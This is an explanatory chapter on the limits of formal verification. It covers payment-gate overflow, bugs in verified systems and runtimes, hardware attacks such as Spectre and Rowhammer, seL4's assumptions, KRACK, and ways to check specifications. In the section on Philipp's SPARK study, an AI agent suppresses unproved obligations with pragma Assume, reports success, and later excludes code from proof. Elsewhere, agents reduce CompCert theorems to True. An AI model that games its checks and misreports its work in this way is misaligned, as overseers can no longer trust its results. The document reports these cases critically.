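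## Which assumptions about hardware, operating systems and surroundings have failed?

In the best-studied cases, verified software has failed where the machine or its surroundings differed from the model in the proof. The payment gate's proof used whole numbers of any size, so the gate can fail on a machine that stores only numbers from 0 to 255. If the limit is 250 and the agent has already spent 240, a request for 20 brings the total to 260. The machine stores this as 4, so the gate pays, and the agent can then spend another 246.

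One repair is to prove that spent + a never exceeds 255, so that machine arithmetic agrees with ordinary arithmetic. Since spent never exceeds the limit, it is enough that limit + a ≤ 255. With a limit of 250, this would rule out any request above 5, so the programmer would switch to 64-bit numbers, which can be as large as about 1.8 × 10^19. If the gate refuses every request above a billion cents before it adds anything, no sum comes near that size for any realistic limit, and the old proof applies. Without this check, the agent, which chooses the amount, could request 2^64 − 10 cents, and the recorded total would fall by 10.

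The other repair is to put the machine's addition into the proof, so that the new total is (spent + a) mod 256, the remainder after division by 256. The old invariant, spent ≤ limit, is still true of this gate. A recorded total of 4 is within the limit, although 260 has left the account. The specifier therefore has to add a number called paid, which has no upper limit, exists only in the proof and counts the money that has really gone. The new invariant is that spent = paid and paid ≤ limit, and a successful payment preserves it only if this formula holds:

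```
spent = paid ∧ paid ≤ limit ∧ (spent + a) mod 256 ≤ limit
    ⇒  (spent + a) mod 256 = paid + a  ∧  paid + a ≤ limit
```

For a total of 240 and a request for 20, the upper line is true and the lower one claims that 4 = 260. The proof fails, and the programmer has to change the test to a ≤ limit − spent. The subtraction cannot go below zero, because spent ≤ limit. Any request that passes the new test gives a sum within the limit, so the sum cannot wrap round. (Proofs about neural networks have a similar problem with the rounded numbers that computers use in place of exact ones.)

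A proof about the gate's source code makes assumptions about more than arithmetic. The table lists other assumptions, including ones about the compiler, the memory chips and the people who use the gate. A runtime library is code that comes with a programming language and does jobs such as reserving memory while a program runs.

| Layer | What the proof assumes | What could happen to the gate if this is false |
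|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code means | The machine code omits the test against the limit |
| Runtime library | It reserves as much memory as the program asks for, or stops | Other data overwrites the total |
| Operating system | Data the gate has saved survives a crash | The gate restarts with an old, lower total |
| Processor | Other programs learn nothing from how instructions run | Another program reads the gate's password for the bank |
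| Physical memory | A stored number changes only when a program changes it | A total of 240 turns into 112 |
| Users and administrators | Requests have the expected form, and nobody bypasses the gate | One request counts as two, or payments go unrecorded |

A compiler can fail even when most of it has a proof. Random testing found 11 bugs in CompCert's unproved parts, and it remained useful after the developers fixed them. Commenting on Regehr's blog post *Trust, But Verify*, someone who had worked on CompCert described adding a larger integer type, which created new cases throughout the compiler. Random tests found several that the developers had missed, where CompCert stopped with an internal error. This doesn't violate the theorem, but a user whose program fails to compile would still call it a bug.

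### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The most thorough study of such assumptions is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet is written in Dafny and C#, while Verdi and Chapar are written in Coq and OCaml. In such systems, several servers keep copies of the same data so that the service survives if one crashes. The servers follow a protocol, or set of rules, to agree on the order of changes, and programmers find these protocols very hard to implement correctly.

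The researchers read the code, sent the servers malformed and duplicated messages, and simulated disk errors. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in what they call the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the clients. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. Many of the bugs in the shim layer came from plausible but false beliefs about the operating system:

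| What the developers assumed | System | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One call to the operating system returns a client's whole request | Verdi | Part of a request arrived and the server crashed |
| A file that will not open does not exist | Verdi | After a temporary error, the server silently ignored its saved data |
| The server will not crash between deleting its old saved data and writing the new | Verdi | A crash at that moment lost the data |
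| The network delivers each message once | Chapar | A server applied an old update again and overwrote a newer one |
| Clients send no line breaks inside a value | Verdi | One request ran as several commands |
| Enough memory is available for unfinished function calls | Verdi | A server crashed when another was more than 500,000 requests behind |

The crash in the bottom row occurred in code that Coq had generated from a verified function that calls itself once for each missing request. Coq had proved that these calls eventually stop, but its model doesn't limit how many can be unfinished at once, and a real machine runs out of memory for them.

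Together, two of the tool bugs would have let IronFleet's build tool approve any program, even one that asserts a falsehood. The automatic prover supplied with IronFleet could not start, because the package mixed a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. The build tool should have reported this, but it stopped reading the output at a line that gave zero errors and missed the message that the prover had failed. Neither bug was in the core of the verifier, which does the logical reasoning. The developers fixed both bugs.

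More than eight months of searching revealed no bug in how any of the three systems implemented its protocol. One year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs among 555. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are far larger and have far more users. Derek Jones (2017) raised a different objection in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list. He wanted a comparison with systems that people had checked by other methods at the same cost, to see which method gives the most reliable software, a question the study cannot answer.

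All 16 bugs were in the components at the boundary or in code that depended on them, although these components typically had only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs took on trust. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no bugs in its shim layer. Fonseca and colleagues explain the pattern by redundancy. A verified component breaks a proved property only if a programmer makes a mistake in the code and someone also makes a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier, whereas a single mistake in the shim layer can crash a server. Their tests, which focus on this boundary, detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

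### lean-zip: a proved program and its runtime

A similar pattern appeared in April 2026 in a program that an AI system had written and proved. zlib is a C library for compressing data that countless programs include. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, reported that Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had got Claude to convert it to Lean with minimal guidance. Claude had no special training for theorem proving. The new version, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved that compressing data and decompressing the result returns the original:

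```
for all data shorter than 1,073,741,824 bytes and every compression level:
    decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

The one-gigabyte limit came from how Claude constructed the proof, and de Moura expected such limits to disappear as the tools improve. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a set of slides from March, summed up the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." This claim is broader than the theorem, which included the size limit. By June, Lean FRO was presenting a version that replaced this limit with a maximum output size.

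The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, asked a Claude agent to break the program. The agent received the Lean code without its theorems and documentation, so that it would not learn that the code had a proof and give up early. It ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs and check for crashes, and used tools that detect memory errors. It also wrote 48 attack files modelled on known weaknesses in zlib. The fuzzers ran the software 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours and found four inputs that crashed it, but no memory error in the application code.

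They did find a memory error in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, using the extra 24 for its own records. A ZIP archive records the size of each file inside it, and a 156-byte archive can give a size of 2^64 − 1, the largest 64-bit number. Adding 24 makes the sum wrap round to 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and lets the program read far more than that into them, which can overwrite adjacent memory. This is the same error as in the payment gate, and it affected every version of Lean up to then. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.28.1, dated 14 April, list a repair and additional checks that turn any similar overflow in future into a crash.

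The other fault was in lean-zip itself, in the parser that reads the structure of an archive. Nobody had proved anything about this parser. If the size recorded in an archive was several exabytes, the parser tried to allocate that much memory and the program crashed. The ordinary unzip program avoids this by comparing the recorded size with the size of the archive.

In an online discussion of the blog post (bumbledraven, 2026), the commenter ctmnt objected that the post's title was misleading because the post reports no error in the proved code. Others replied that users run the whole program, and that someone who loses money through a memory error will not care that it was in the runtime. ctmnt is right on the narrow question, since neither fault contradicts the theorem. But the program was still open to attack, and de Moura's promise that proof "provides a guarantee" could easily lead a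 user to expect otherwise.

The clean result for the proved code is also weaker evidence for the theorem than it appears, because the tools looked for crashes and memory errors, while the theorem is about getting the original data back. Lean's type system prevents most memory errors even without such a theorem, and the Claude agent credited the type system when it praised the code. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed. It doesn't establish what decompression does with the bytes an attacker would send, which no compressor produced.

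### Processors that leak and memory that changes

Most processor models describe what each instruction does to the stored numbers but not how long it takes, so a program verified against one can still leak secrets through its timing. Suppose the payment gate asks for a four-digit code and compares it one digit at a time, stopping at the first mistake. Its answers are always right, but a slower refusal means more digits were correct. Someone who can measure the delay needs at most 40 guesses instead of 10,000.

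Programmers who write cryptographic software avoid this by making the running time independent of secrets. In January 2018, researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that made this discipline insufficient on many processors. They exploit speculation, the practice of guessing what a program will do next and starting on it early. A typical Spectre attack works as follows:

1. A program reads entry i of a table only if i is within the table. The attacker supplies many valid values, so that the processor comes to predict that the test will succeed.
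2. The attacker supplies an i beyond the end of the table. Before the test has finished, the processor reads the secret stored there and loads another memory location that depends on it.
3. The test fails and the processor discards the results. However, the location it loaded is still in the cache, a small and fast memory for recently used data.
4. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each possible location. The fast one reveals the secret.

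In Meltdown, the processor briefly let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory before blocking the access, and the read left the same kind of trace. Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) write in *Granite* that new attacks of this sort keep appearing despite years of countermeasures.

This did not make any proof of functional correctness false, since every program still computed the right results, but it showed that proofs of secrecy had used a model that left out some of the ways information can escape. seL4's confidentiality proof, for instance, excludes timing, so attacks through the cache can leak information without contradicting the proof.

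Rowhammer breaks the assumption that memory changes only when an instruction writes to it. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges in closely packed rows. In 2014, researchers showed that repeatedly reading the same rows in ordinary chips could disturb neighbouring rows and flip bits there. Others later used the effect to take control of a computer from a program with few permissions. Suppose the gate has a limit of 250 and its total is 240, which is 11110000 in binary. If the leftmost bit flips, the total becomes 112 and the gate will approve up to 138 more, even though its code is correct.

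seL4's developers acknowledge that their proof does not apply if a cosmic ray changes the memory, and they add that tests don't help against this either. Cosmic rays strike at random, so engineers can estimate how often they cause errors and add memory that corrects most of them. With Rowhammer, an attacker chooses when to try and can keep trying, so an estimate for random faults may be far too optimistic. An AI agent that can run its own programs on the gate's computer would be in the same position as such an attacker.

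### What seL4 assumes, and what its developers have removed

The seL4 kernel team publishes its assumptions and has updated the list as the proofs improved. *The Proof*, an archived Trustworthy Systems page, has an older version of the list, so readers can see what has changed.

| Assumption | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| The compiler and the linker, which joins compiled pieces into one program, work correctly | Removed on processor types for which the team checks the machine code |
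| Handwritten assembly code is correct | Down from about 600 lines to about 340 on ARM |
| Startup code leaves the kernel in a correct state | Still assumed for about 1,200 lines, although the team once proved an earlier version against a detailed specification |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly | Still assumed |
| The kernel's own view of memory stays stable while it runs | Partly proved, but people had to choose the conditions to prove |
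| Devices that access memory directly do not overwrite the kernel | Still assumed, although the older page mentions work to remove it |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | Still assumed |
| Information escapes only through channels in the model | Still assumed for confidentiality, and known to be false |

The team also takes for granted that its logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked the proof correctly.

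The entry on the kernel's view of memory is easy to overlook. Elsewhere in the proof, Isabelle rejects any argument with a missing step. Here the team worked out by hand which conditions would keep memory stable, and Isabelle checked only that the kernel meets them, so it would not detect a missing condition. The entry on devices matters in practice because network cards and disks commonly access memory directly. Their drivers run outside the kernel, but a faulty driver could make its device overwrite the kernel. According to seL4's developers, the kernel's proof holds only if such drivers have proofs of their own.

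seL4's functional proof covers 32-bit and 64-bit ARM, RISC-V and Intel-style processors, but according to seL4's list of caveats, the machine-code check is available only for 32-bit ARM and RISC-V. On the other two, users still have to trust the compiler. For the security proofs, seL4's developers also assume that whoever sets up the system has configured the permissions correctly.

### Moving an assumption further down

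The proof no longer assumes that the compiler is correct, but it still makes assumptions about translation. The check on the machine code needs a formal model of the processor and relies on four tools. The team says that two of these, Z3 and SONOLAR, give less assurance than Isabelle. The proofs about Signal made a similar exchange, and their 26,000 trusted lines include a processor model.

Trusting a processor model is usually better than trusting a compiler, because the model is much smaller, many projects can share it, and people can test it by running the same instructions on the model and on real chips. But a chip can still differ from its model, as the designers of VIPER discovered. The next step is to prove that the processor's design agrees with the model. Engineers write such designs at the register-transfer level, which describes what the processor's internal registers contain on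 each clock tick, and tools turn the description into a circuit.

Granite is a method for proving together, in Coq, that such a design computes the right results and that its timing reveals nothing it shouldn't. It starts from a leakage contract, which specifies what may affect timing for each instruction. Under the usual contract for cryptography, an addition must reveal nothing, a load may reveal the address but not the data, and a branch may reveal which way it went.

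Multiplication shows why a contract has to be precise. To save time, a designer might build a multiplier that finishes in one clock tick if either number is zero and takes several ticks otherwise. The contract must then state that the timing of a multiplication reveals whether one of the numbers is zero, and programmers must not multiply secrets that could be zero. Otherwise, programmers may assume that multiplication always takes the same time. Lau and colleagues report that HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, relies on this assumption, although the time varies on some ARM and Intel-type processors.

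For a processor that behaves predictably, the property to prove is:

```
if    for all secrets x and y:  leaks(program, x)  = leaks(program, y)
then  for all secrets x and y:  timing(program, x) = timing(program, y)
```

Here `leaks` is the sequence of events that the contract allows to affect timing, and `timing` is what an observer sees on the chip's external connections at each tick. The programmer has to establish the upper line, and the processor's designer has to guarantee that the lower line follows. A processor vulnerable to Spectre would not meet this guarantee, because its timing could vary with a secret that is not among the permitted events.

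Real processors can also behave in more than one permitted way, and ordinary refinement does not control which. For example, a specification may allow a processor to respond to an interrupt, an outside signal the processor must handle, after any instruction. A design that responds at once if a secret bit is 1, and later if it is 0, is therefore a correct refinement, even though it reveals the secret. Granite prevents this by requiring a proof that public information alone determines such choices.

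Lau and colleagues applied the method to a small processor with branch prediction and interrupts. They then proved that a static analysis, a program that examines code without running it, correctly identifies programs whose permitted events don't depend on secrets. For the encryption program Salsa20, they combined these results into one Coq theorem about the program running on that processor. The leakage contract doesn't appear in the theorem, so a mistake in the contract could have made the proof fail but could not make the theorem false.

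The proof relies on new assumptions. People have to trust the program that converts the design from Coq into SystemVerilog, a hardware description language, as well as the tools and the factory that make the chip. The proof covers one core with a small set of instructions and excludes power consumption, radio emissions and physical access. Rowhammer would remain possible because it acts on memory chips, not the processor's logic. Commercial processors are far more complex. According to Lau and colleagues, none of the defences that other researchers have proposed against Spectre-style attacks has a verified implementation at the register-transfer level. A company that runs its payment gate on a rented server therefore can't yet get such a guarantee for its hardware.

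### How to read a claim that software is "formally verified"

1. Read the theorem, including its conditions, and compare it with the advertisement. If no theorem is available, the claim means very little.
2. Find out which version of which file it covers, and on which hardware. seL4's developers warn that not all of their proved properties are available on every platform and in every configuration.
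3. Identify the code that runs alongside the proved part, such as parsers, runtime libraries and drivers. Some projects make this easy. The discussion *Which code is verified?* on seL4's forum explains that Isabelle requires either a proof or an explicit assumption for every C function the kernel can call, and otherwise the whole proof fails.
4. For each assumption, ask who has checked it and whether an attacker could make it false on purpose. Overflow may be very unlikely with ordinary payments and still be easy for an agent that can choose any amount.
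5. Look for tests at the boundary of the proof, with full disks, duplicated messages and absurdly large inputs.
6. Run the checker again on a clean machine, and give it a false statement too. If it accepts that, as IronFleet's build tool would have done, its approval of the real program is worthless.

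## How can anyone tell that the specification is right?

Even with a valid proof and a machine that matches its environment model, the payment gate can fail its owner if the specification is wrong. With a limit of 250, this could happen in at least three ways.

If the gate refuses every payment, its total stays at 0, so the invariant spent ≤ limit always holds and the proof succeeds. This specification is too weak because it forbids overspending but never requires the gate to pay anyone.

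The limit might apply to each account separately. If the agent opens a second account and spends 250 from each, the gate meets its specification, but the company pays out 500. The specification has the wrong scope because it covers only one account, while the owner cares about all of the company's money.

A programmer might also have given amounts the wrong type by declaring them as integers, which can be negative. With 240 spent, a request for −200 passes the test and lowers the recorded total to 40, so the agent can spend another 210. If the bank ignores the negative payment, 450 leaves the account although the gate's total never exceeds 250.

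### Weak, strong, vacuous and infeasible

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) defines some of these faults exactly, by the number of results that a specification allows for each input that meets the precondition.

| Term | Definition | Example for the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Some input is permitted, and each permitted input has exactly one allowed result | The new total is spent + a if that is within the limit, and otherwise spent |
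| Weak | Some permitted input has more than one allowed result | The new total is at most the limit |
| Vacuous | No input is permitted | The precondition is limit < 0 |
| Infeasible | Some permitted input has no allowed result | The gate must pay every request and stay within the limit |

If the limit is 100, the current total is 60 and the request is for 30, the weak specification allows any new total from 0 to 100, although only 90 is correct.

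Weak specifications are common in the collections that researchers use to test AI systems. Silva and colleagues examined 3,910 verified Dafny functions from two such collections and found that 3,323 had weak specifications. One function calculates how many rungs a ladder needs so that no step is too high, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always answers 0 also passes the verifier.

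A strong specification can still be wrong. The gate with a limit for each account and the gate that accepts negative amounts are both wrong, though each allows exactly one result for every request. A weak specification is not always a mistake either, since seL4's abstract specification deliberately leaves open which program runs next. A tool can therefore count the allowed results, but somebody still has to decide whether they are the right ones.

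### KRACK: a step outside the proof

WPA2, a standard that protects Wi-Fi networks, begins each connection with a handshake in which a device and an access point agree on a fresh key. In 2005, researchers proved the handshake secure. As Vanhoef (2017), in slides called *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, explains, this meant that the negotiated key stays secret. Other researchers had proved the encryption method secure as well. Vanhoef and Piessens, in a paper also called *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, nevertheless broke the protection of a handshake that had survived for 14 years. Their attack, known as KRACK, works without learning the key:

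1. The device receives the third message of the handshake, installs the key and starts numbering its packets.
2. The attacker blocks the device's reply, so the access point sends the third message again, as it would if the reply had been lost by accident.
3. The device installs the same key again and restarts its numbering.

The encryption combines each packet with a stream of secret bits that depends on the key and the packet's number. If a packet number repeats under the same key, the stream repeats too. In the formulas below, p₁ and p₂ are two packets, k is the repeated stream, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ.

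```
c₁ = p₁ ⊕ k
c₂ = p₂ ⊕ k
c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂
```

The attacker can record the encrypted packets c₁ and c₂ and combine them, which cancels the stream. Anyone who can guess the content of one packet can then calculate that of the other.

The key stayed secret, so the 2005 theorem is still true. But its model contained no repeated messages, and nobody had proved that the handshake and the encryption were secure when used together. This is the same kind of fault as the limit on a single account.

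### Comparing models of Signal and WhatsApp with the apps

Comparing a model with the running software can reveal steps missing from the model. In *From Specs to Apps*, Said, Naska and colleagues (2026) recorded the calls that Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web made to their cryptographic and network functions. A program called SpecMon then checked whether the rules of a formal model could explain each call. They used a closely related version of each model to prove security properties in Tamarin, a tool for verifying protocols.

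Said and colleagues began with a Signal model that derived a conversation's first sending key directly from a fresh secret. SpecMon rejected the recording because the real app performs another key exchange before it encrypts the first message. They then added the missing step to the model.

Said and colleagues had no earlier model of WhatsApp, so they built one from recordings. The model showed that WhatsApp Web sends read receipts outside the Double Ratchet, the part of the protocol that keeps changing the keys, whereas Signal sends them through it. WhatsApp therefore renews some keys less often and might take longer to become secure again after a temporary break-in. The researchers found no attack based on this and do not conclude that WhatsApp is less secure.

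They also introduced faults to test the monitor. It detected when an app skipped a signature check or sent a secret in an extra message. It missed a secret hidden in the text of an ordinary chat message, because the model represents that text as a single value with no internal structure.

The comparison covers only the apps' recorded behaviour. Since the WhatsApp model came from the app's behaviour, a match shows that the model is realistic, but not that the app does what it should. The Tamarin proofs address whether it does. However, they use simplified models, and Said and colleagues justify most of the simplifications only informally.

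### AI agents that wrote verified security software

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes the most detailed test of what such proofs miss when an AI system writes everything. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had AI agents write encryption routines, protocols for secure connections and a chat client in SPARK. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8. They started from a published standard or an English description, wrote tests, contracts (a function's precondition and postcondition) and code, and ran SPARK's proof tool, GNATprove. If a check failed, they made repairs and tried again. Philipp gave general directions and reviewed the results, but wrote no code, contracts or proofs himself.

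Three weaker kinds of check supplemented the proofs. Known-answer tests compared the program's output with published correct results. Interoperability tests connected it to independent software such as OpenSSH. Other tools checked whether its running time depended on secrets.

The tools proved all 49,280 obligations for about 77,700 lines of code, but the proofs established functional correctness mainly for simpler routines, such as hash functions and AES encryption. For the protocols and the encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers, they established only that the code had no run-time errors, such as overflow or reading outside an array.

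Philipp describes four situations in which the automatic proofs were not enough:

| Situation | Why the automatic proofs were not enough | What dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| An encoder gave wrong results for larger key sizes | No obligation described the right encoding | Known-answer tests for those sizes |
| The program built its SSH keys from fields in the wrong order | No obligation covered the rule for building keys | A connection to OpenSSH |
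| Running times might reveal secrets | Proofs about results do not cover time | Tools that check timing |
| Two mathematical facts remained unproved | The automatic solvers could not prove them | Proofs that the agent wrote in Isabelle |

The two facts went unproved because of limits in the solvers, not a defect in the software. The problems with the encoder and the SSH keys were real bugs, yet every proof succeeded despite them.

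The encoder was part of FrodoKEM, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key. The encoder spreads the bits of a message over a grid of numbers called coefficients. The smallest version of FrodoKEM puts two bits into each coefficient, and the larger versions put in three or four. The agent's encoder always used two. It never overflowed or read outside an array, so it met every obligation. It also passed the known-answer tests for the smallest version and failed only those for the larger versions.

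Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification, but it is more accurate to say that the relevant specification was missing, since he lists FrodoKEM as proved only to be free of run-time errors. A contract stating the right number of bits for each version would have exposed the bug, but the agent would have written that contract too and could have put the same "two" in it.

SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, has a similar rule for building keys. The agent swapped two fields:

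```
standard:   HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)
agent:      HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)
```

The symbol ‖ joins two strings. The handshake with OpenSSH doesn't use these keys, so it succeeded, but the first encrypted packet failed. If Philipp had connected two copies of the agent's program instead, both would have derived the same wrong keys and could have decrypted each other's packets.

When the agent could not prove some obligations for another encryption scheme, it also cheated by suppressing them with `pragma Assume` and reporting success. Philipp noticed and forbade this, but the agent later excluded code from proof in many places through a setting that also has legitimate uses.

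### Contracts for C libraries

Each function in a library can meet its contract even when the contracts don't fit together. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Accord, a system in which AI agents write contracts and Coq proofs for C libraries. Accord proved memory safety for 259 functions.

One of Accord's examples is a function that adds an item to a list. A contract could guarantee only that some valid list exists afterwards. This is easy to prove, but it leaves the list's length unspecified. The contract therefore isn't enough to prove that a program may next call the function that measures the list, which requires the length to fit into a machine integer. To expose such gaps, Accord also describes which sequences of calls are allowed and proves that each call provides what the next one needs.

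For comparison, Li and colleagues gave a SHA-256 hashing library to a general-purpose coding agent that did not use Accord's procedure. The agent's contract for the functions that prepare a new calculation allowed the caller to pass a null pointer, which refers to no object, but required a complete object to exist at that address afterwards. The code returns an error in this case, so no normal return could satisfy the contract. Trying to prove these functions correct would have exposed the mistake, but the agent had not done so. It had proved two functions that call them, relying on the faulty contract.

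A precondition that excludes too much can hide a bug. In a library for the Classic McEliece encryption method, failed key generation can leave part of a private key without a value, and a later comparison may read that part. Accord's contracts rule out this sequence of calls, so the proof succeeded even though the fault is still in the code.

### How to check a specification

*Intent Formalization* (2026) points out that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct, because what the user wants is not written down anywhere as a formula. People can still find many mistakes by testing the specification.

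The simplest way to test a specification is to run it. Someone who tries a request for −200 on an executable specification of the gate will see the total fall. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3*, researchers who wrote formal definitions of C ran them on large collections of programs and compared the results with those of many compilers. Running a specification catches wrong results in the cases people try, but it won't reveal the problem with two accounts if the specification describes only one. Many specifications also contain statements about infinitely many values, which no computer can run directly.

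Known answers provide an independent standard, but they have to include the right cases. The FrodoKEM tests included them only for the larger versions. It also helps to test the specification with wrong answers. When the old total is 60 and the payment is 30, the weak specification of the gate correctly accepts 90 as the new total. It also accepts 60 and 17, but a tester will notice this only by trying wrong totals like these. Nobody publishes known answers for a company's payment gate, so an accountant would have to prepare them.

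A more general check is to prove consequences that a right specification should have. For the gate, these might include:

- Every request within the limit succeeds.
- The recorded total never falls.
- Payments from all accounts together never exceed 250.

A gate that may refuse everything fails the test about successful requests, and one that accepts −200 fails the test about the total. Nobody can state the condition about all accounts until the model contains more than one account, so trying to state it draws attention to the model's scope. A model in which nobody can send a message would keep all messages secret, so Said and colleagues used this method to prove 12 statements showing that every step of their models can happen. The method cannot check a consequence that nobody thinks of.

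One way to find weak specifications is to break the code on purpose and rerun the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may not rule out the fault. Silva and colleagues recall that Fonseca's team tried this on IronFleet, one of the verified distributed systems it studied. The team disabled the code that ignores repeated requests, and the proof still passed because the specification didn't require each request to take effect exactly once. DeepMind's test with two old Signal bugs used the same idea.

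*MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) automates the method with 40 kinds of small change to Dafny programs. Amaral applied it to 794 programs, examined some of the changes that the verifier failed to reject, and found five weak specifications. A change may also survive because it doesn't affect the program's results, so DafnyCert runs the original and changed programs and looks for an input on which they differ. For example, given a ladder whose only rung is at height 463 and steps of at most 1, the original program returns 462 and the changed one returns 0. Such a difference proves that the specification is weak. But this method can't detect a specification that is strong but wrong. If the gate's specification accepts negative amounts, any change to how the gate handles them makes the proof fail, which looks like evidence that the specification is good.

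Two writers can also draft the specification separately and try to prove that their versions are equivalent. If one applies the limit to the company and the other applies it to each account, the proof fails and reveals the disagreement. This kind of comparison exposed the 1,091 theorems that agents had reduced to True when they moved CompCert to Lean. Comparing versions doesn't help when both writers misunderstand the source in the same way, which is more likely if both are copies of one AI model.

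Expert review is the only one of these methods that compares the whole specification with what people want. In the work on C libraries, review took between ten minutes and eight hours per case. One reviewer noticed that a generated contract for SLH-DSA, a signature scheme, required the caller to choose an algorithm before storing a buffer of random data, although the function itself didn't need this. The reviewer looked for the reason and found that a program could store an empty buffer, then choose an algorithm that needs 16 bytes, and the library would read 16 bytes from the empty buffer. The developers have since fixed the bug.

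Reviewers are less reliable at noticing what is missing from a specification. In one of the collections that Silva and colleagues examined, people had labelled 218 specifications as strong or weak. They mislabelled 20, and 19 of those were weak specifications labelled as strong.

### When an AI system drafts the specification too

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports the best results for specifications drafted by AI. Its system, LeetProof, turned descriptions of programming problems into formal specifications, and 97.4% of the specifications matched the intended meaning. Random testing caught two of the seven wrong specifications that an AI judge had accepted. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites a similar finding from another benchmark, where running the specifications revealed errors that an AI judge had missed.

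*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Models had to write a specification from a requirement and faulty code. If the specification is faithful, verification of that code should fail. GPT-5.5 wrote more valid specifications than the other two models, and verification failed more often with them. But only about a third of the GPT-5.5 specifications with which verification failed expressed the requirement correctly. With others, it failed for unrelated reasons, such as errors in the specification. Overall, GPT-5.5 wrote correct specifications only slightly more often than the other models.

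The two studies set different tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable. LeetProof worked from a description of the problem, while the other models also received code that contradicted the requirement. Developers who ask an AI system to specify existing software are closer to the second, less favourable case, because that software may contain bugs.

*Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* argues for accepting imperfect specifications. It compares verification to a ratchet, because whenever people discover a missing property, they add and prove it, and the fault cannot return as long as they maintain the proof. On this view, an AI-drafted specification with some mistakes is a useful start that improves with use. This is persuasive for software whose failures are visible and tolerable, but less so for the payment gate, because an agent that finds the gap before the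 company does could empty an account.

Philipp warns that when one agent writes both a program and its tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both, so the tests pass despite the error. If the agent also writes the contracts, every check can pass, and a company may trust the program more than it would trust unverified code. He proposes that standards bodies publish machine-readable formal specifications, so that the agent no longer writes the standard it has to meet. That would help with encryption, but not with a company's own spending rules, which no standards body publishes.

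Someone has to ask the owner about rules of that kind, preferably without making them read formulas. *Intent Formalization* describes TiCoder, a system that uses tests to ask users what they mean and tries to learn as much as possible from each answer. For the gate, the question could be: "The company has spent 200 from one account. Should the gate now pay 100 from another?" If the owner answers no, the limit cannot apply to each account separately. Somebody has to think of such questions, and it should not be the agent whose spending the gate limits.

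## What can be proved about an AI system itself?

The proof about the payment gate holds whatever the agent requests, because it assumes nothing about how the agent chooses. A proof about the choices would have to cover the neural network that makes them. A network's code determines little of its behaviour. The code is mostly a few loops that multiply inputs by stored numbers, called weights, add up the results and pass them to the next layer. A Coq user could specify these loops and prove them correct, but the theorem would also hold before training, when the weights are random and the network is useless.

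Specifying the behaviour is a bigger obstacle. A colour image of 30 by 30 pixels is 2,700 numbers from 0 to 255, so there are more than 10^6,500 possible images. Specifying "recognise a pedestrian" would take a formula that is true for every image that shows a pedestrian and false for all others. Nobody knows how to write that formula, and anyone who did could use it in place of the network. Developers instead train the network on labelled examples, which specify the right answer only for those images. "Be honest" is harder still to specify, because honesty depends on more than the input and output. "Your parcel has arrived" can be an honest answer, a mistake or a lie, depending on facts that appear in neither the question nor the reply.

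### Local robustness

Narrower properties are easier to state. The most common is local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input don't change the network's answer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define it for several ways of measuring the size of a change. In the simplest, each number in the input may change by at most ε:

```
for every input x′:
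    if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i,  then  class(x′) = class(x)
```

Here x is the given input, xᵢ is one of its numbers (such as a pixel's brightness), and class is the network's answer. The formula compares the network's answers only with each other, so it does not need a definition of a pedestrian. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post therefore counts as robust if it makes the same mistake on every nearby image.

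Suppose the company trains a tiny network to judge from two measurements, x₁ and x₂, whether a payment request looks normal. It has two neurons of the most common kind, called ReLU, which replace a negative sum with 0:

```
h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
y  = h₁ − h₂ − 1          normal if y > 0
```

For the request (8, 4), h₁ is 12, h₂ is 4 and y is 7, so the network calls it normal. To prove that this answer is robust for ε = 1, one can replace each number with an interval and carry the intervals through the network:

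```
x₁ is in [7, 9]          x₂ is in [3, 5]
x₁ + x₂ is in [10, 14]   so h₁ is in [10, 14]
x₁ − x₂ is in [2, 6]     so h₂ is in [2, 6]
y is in [10 − 6 − 1, 14 − 2 − 1] = [3, 11]
```

Since y is always positive, the answer is "normal" for every request in the region, although there are infinitely many of them.

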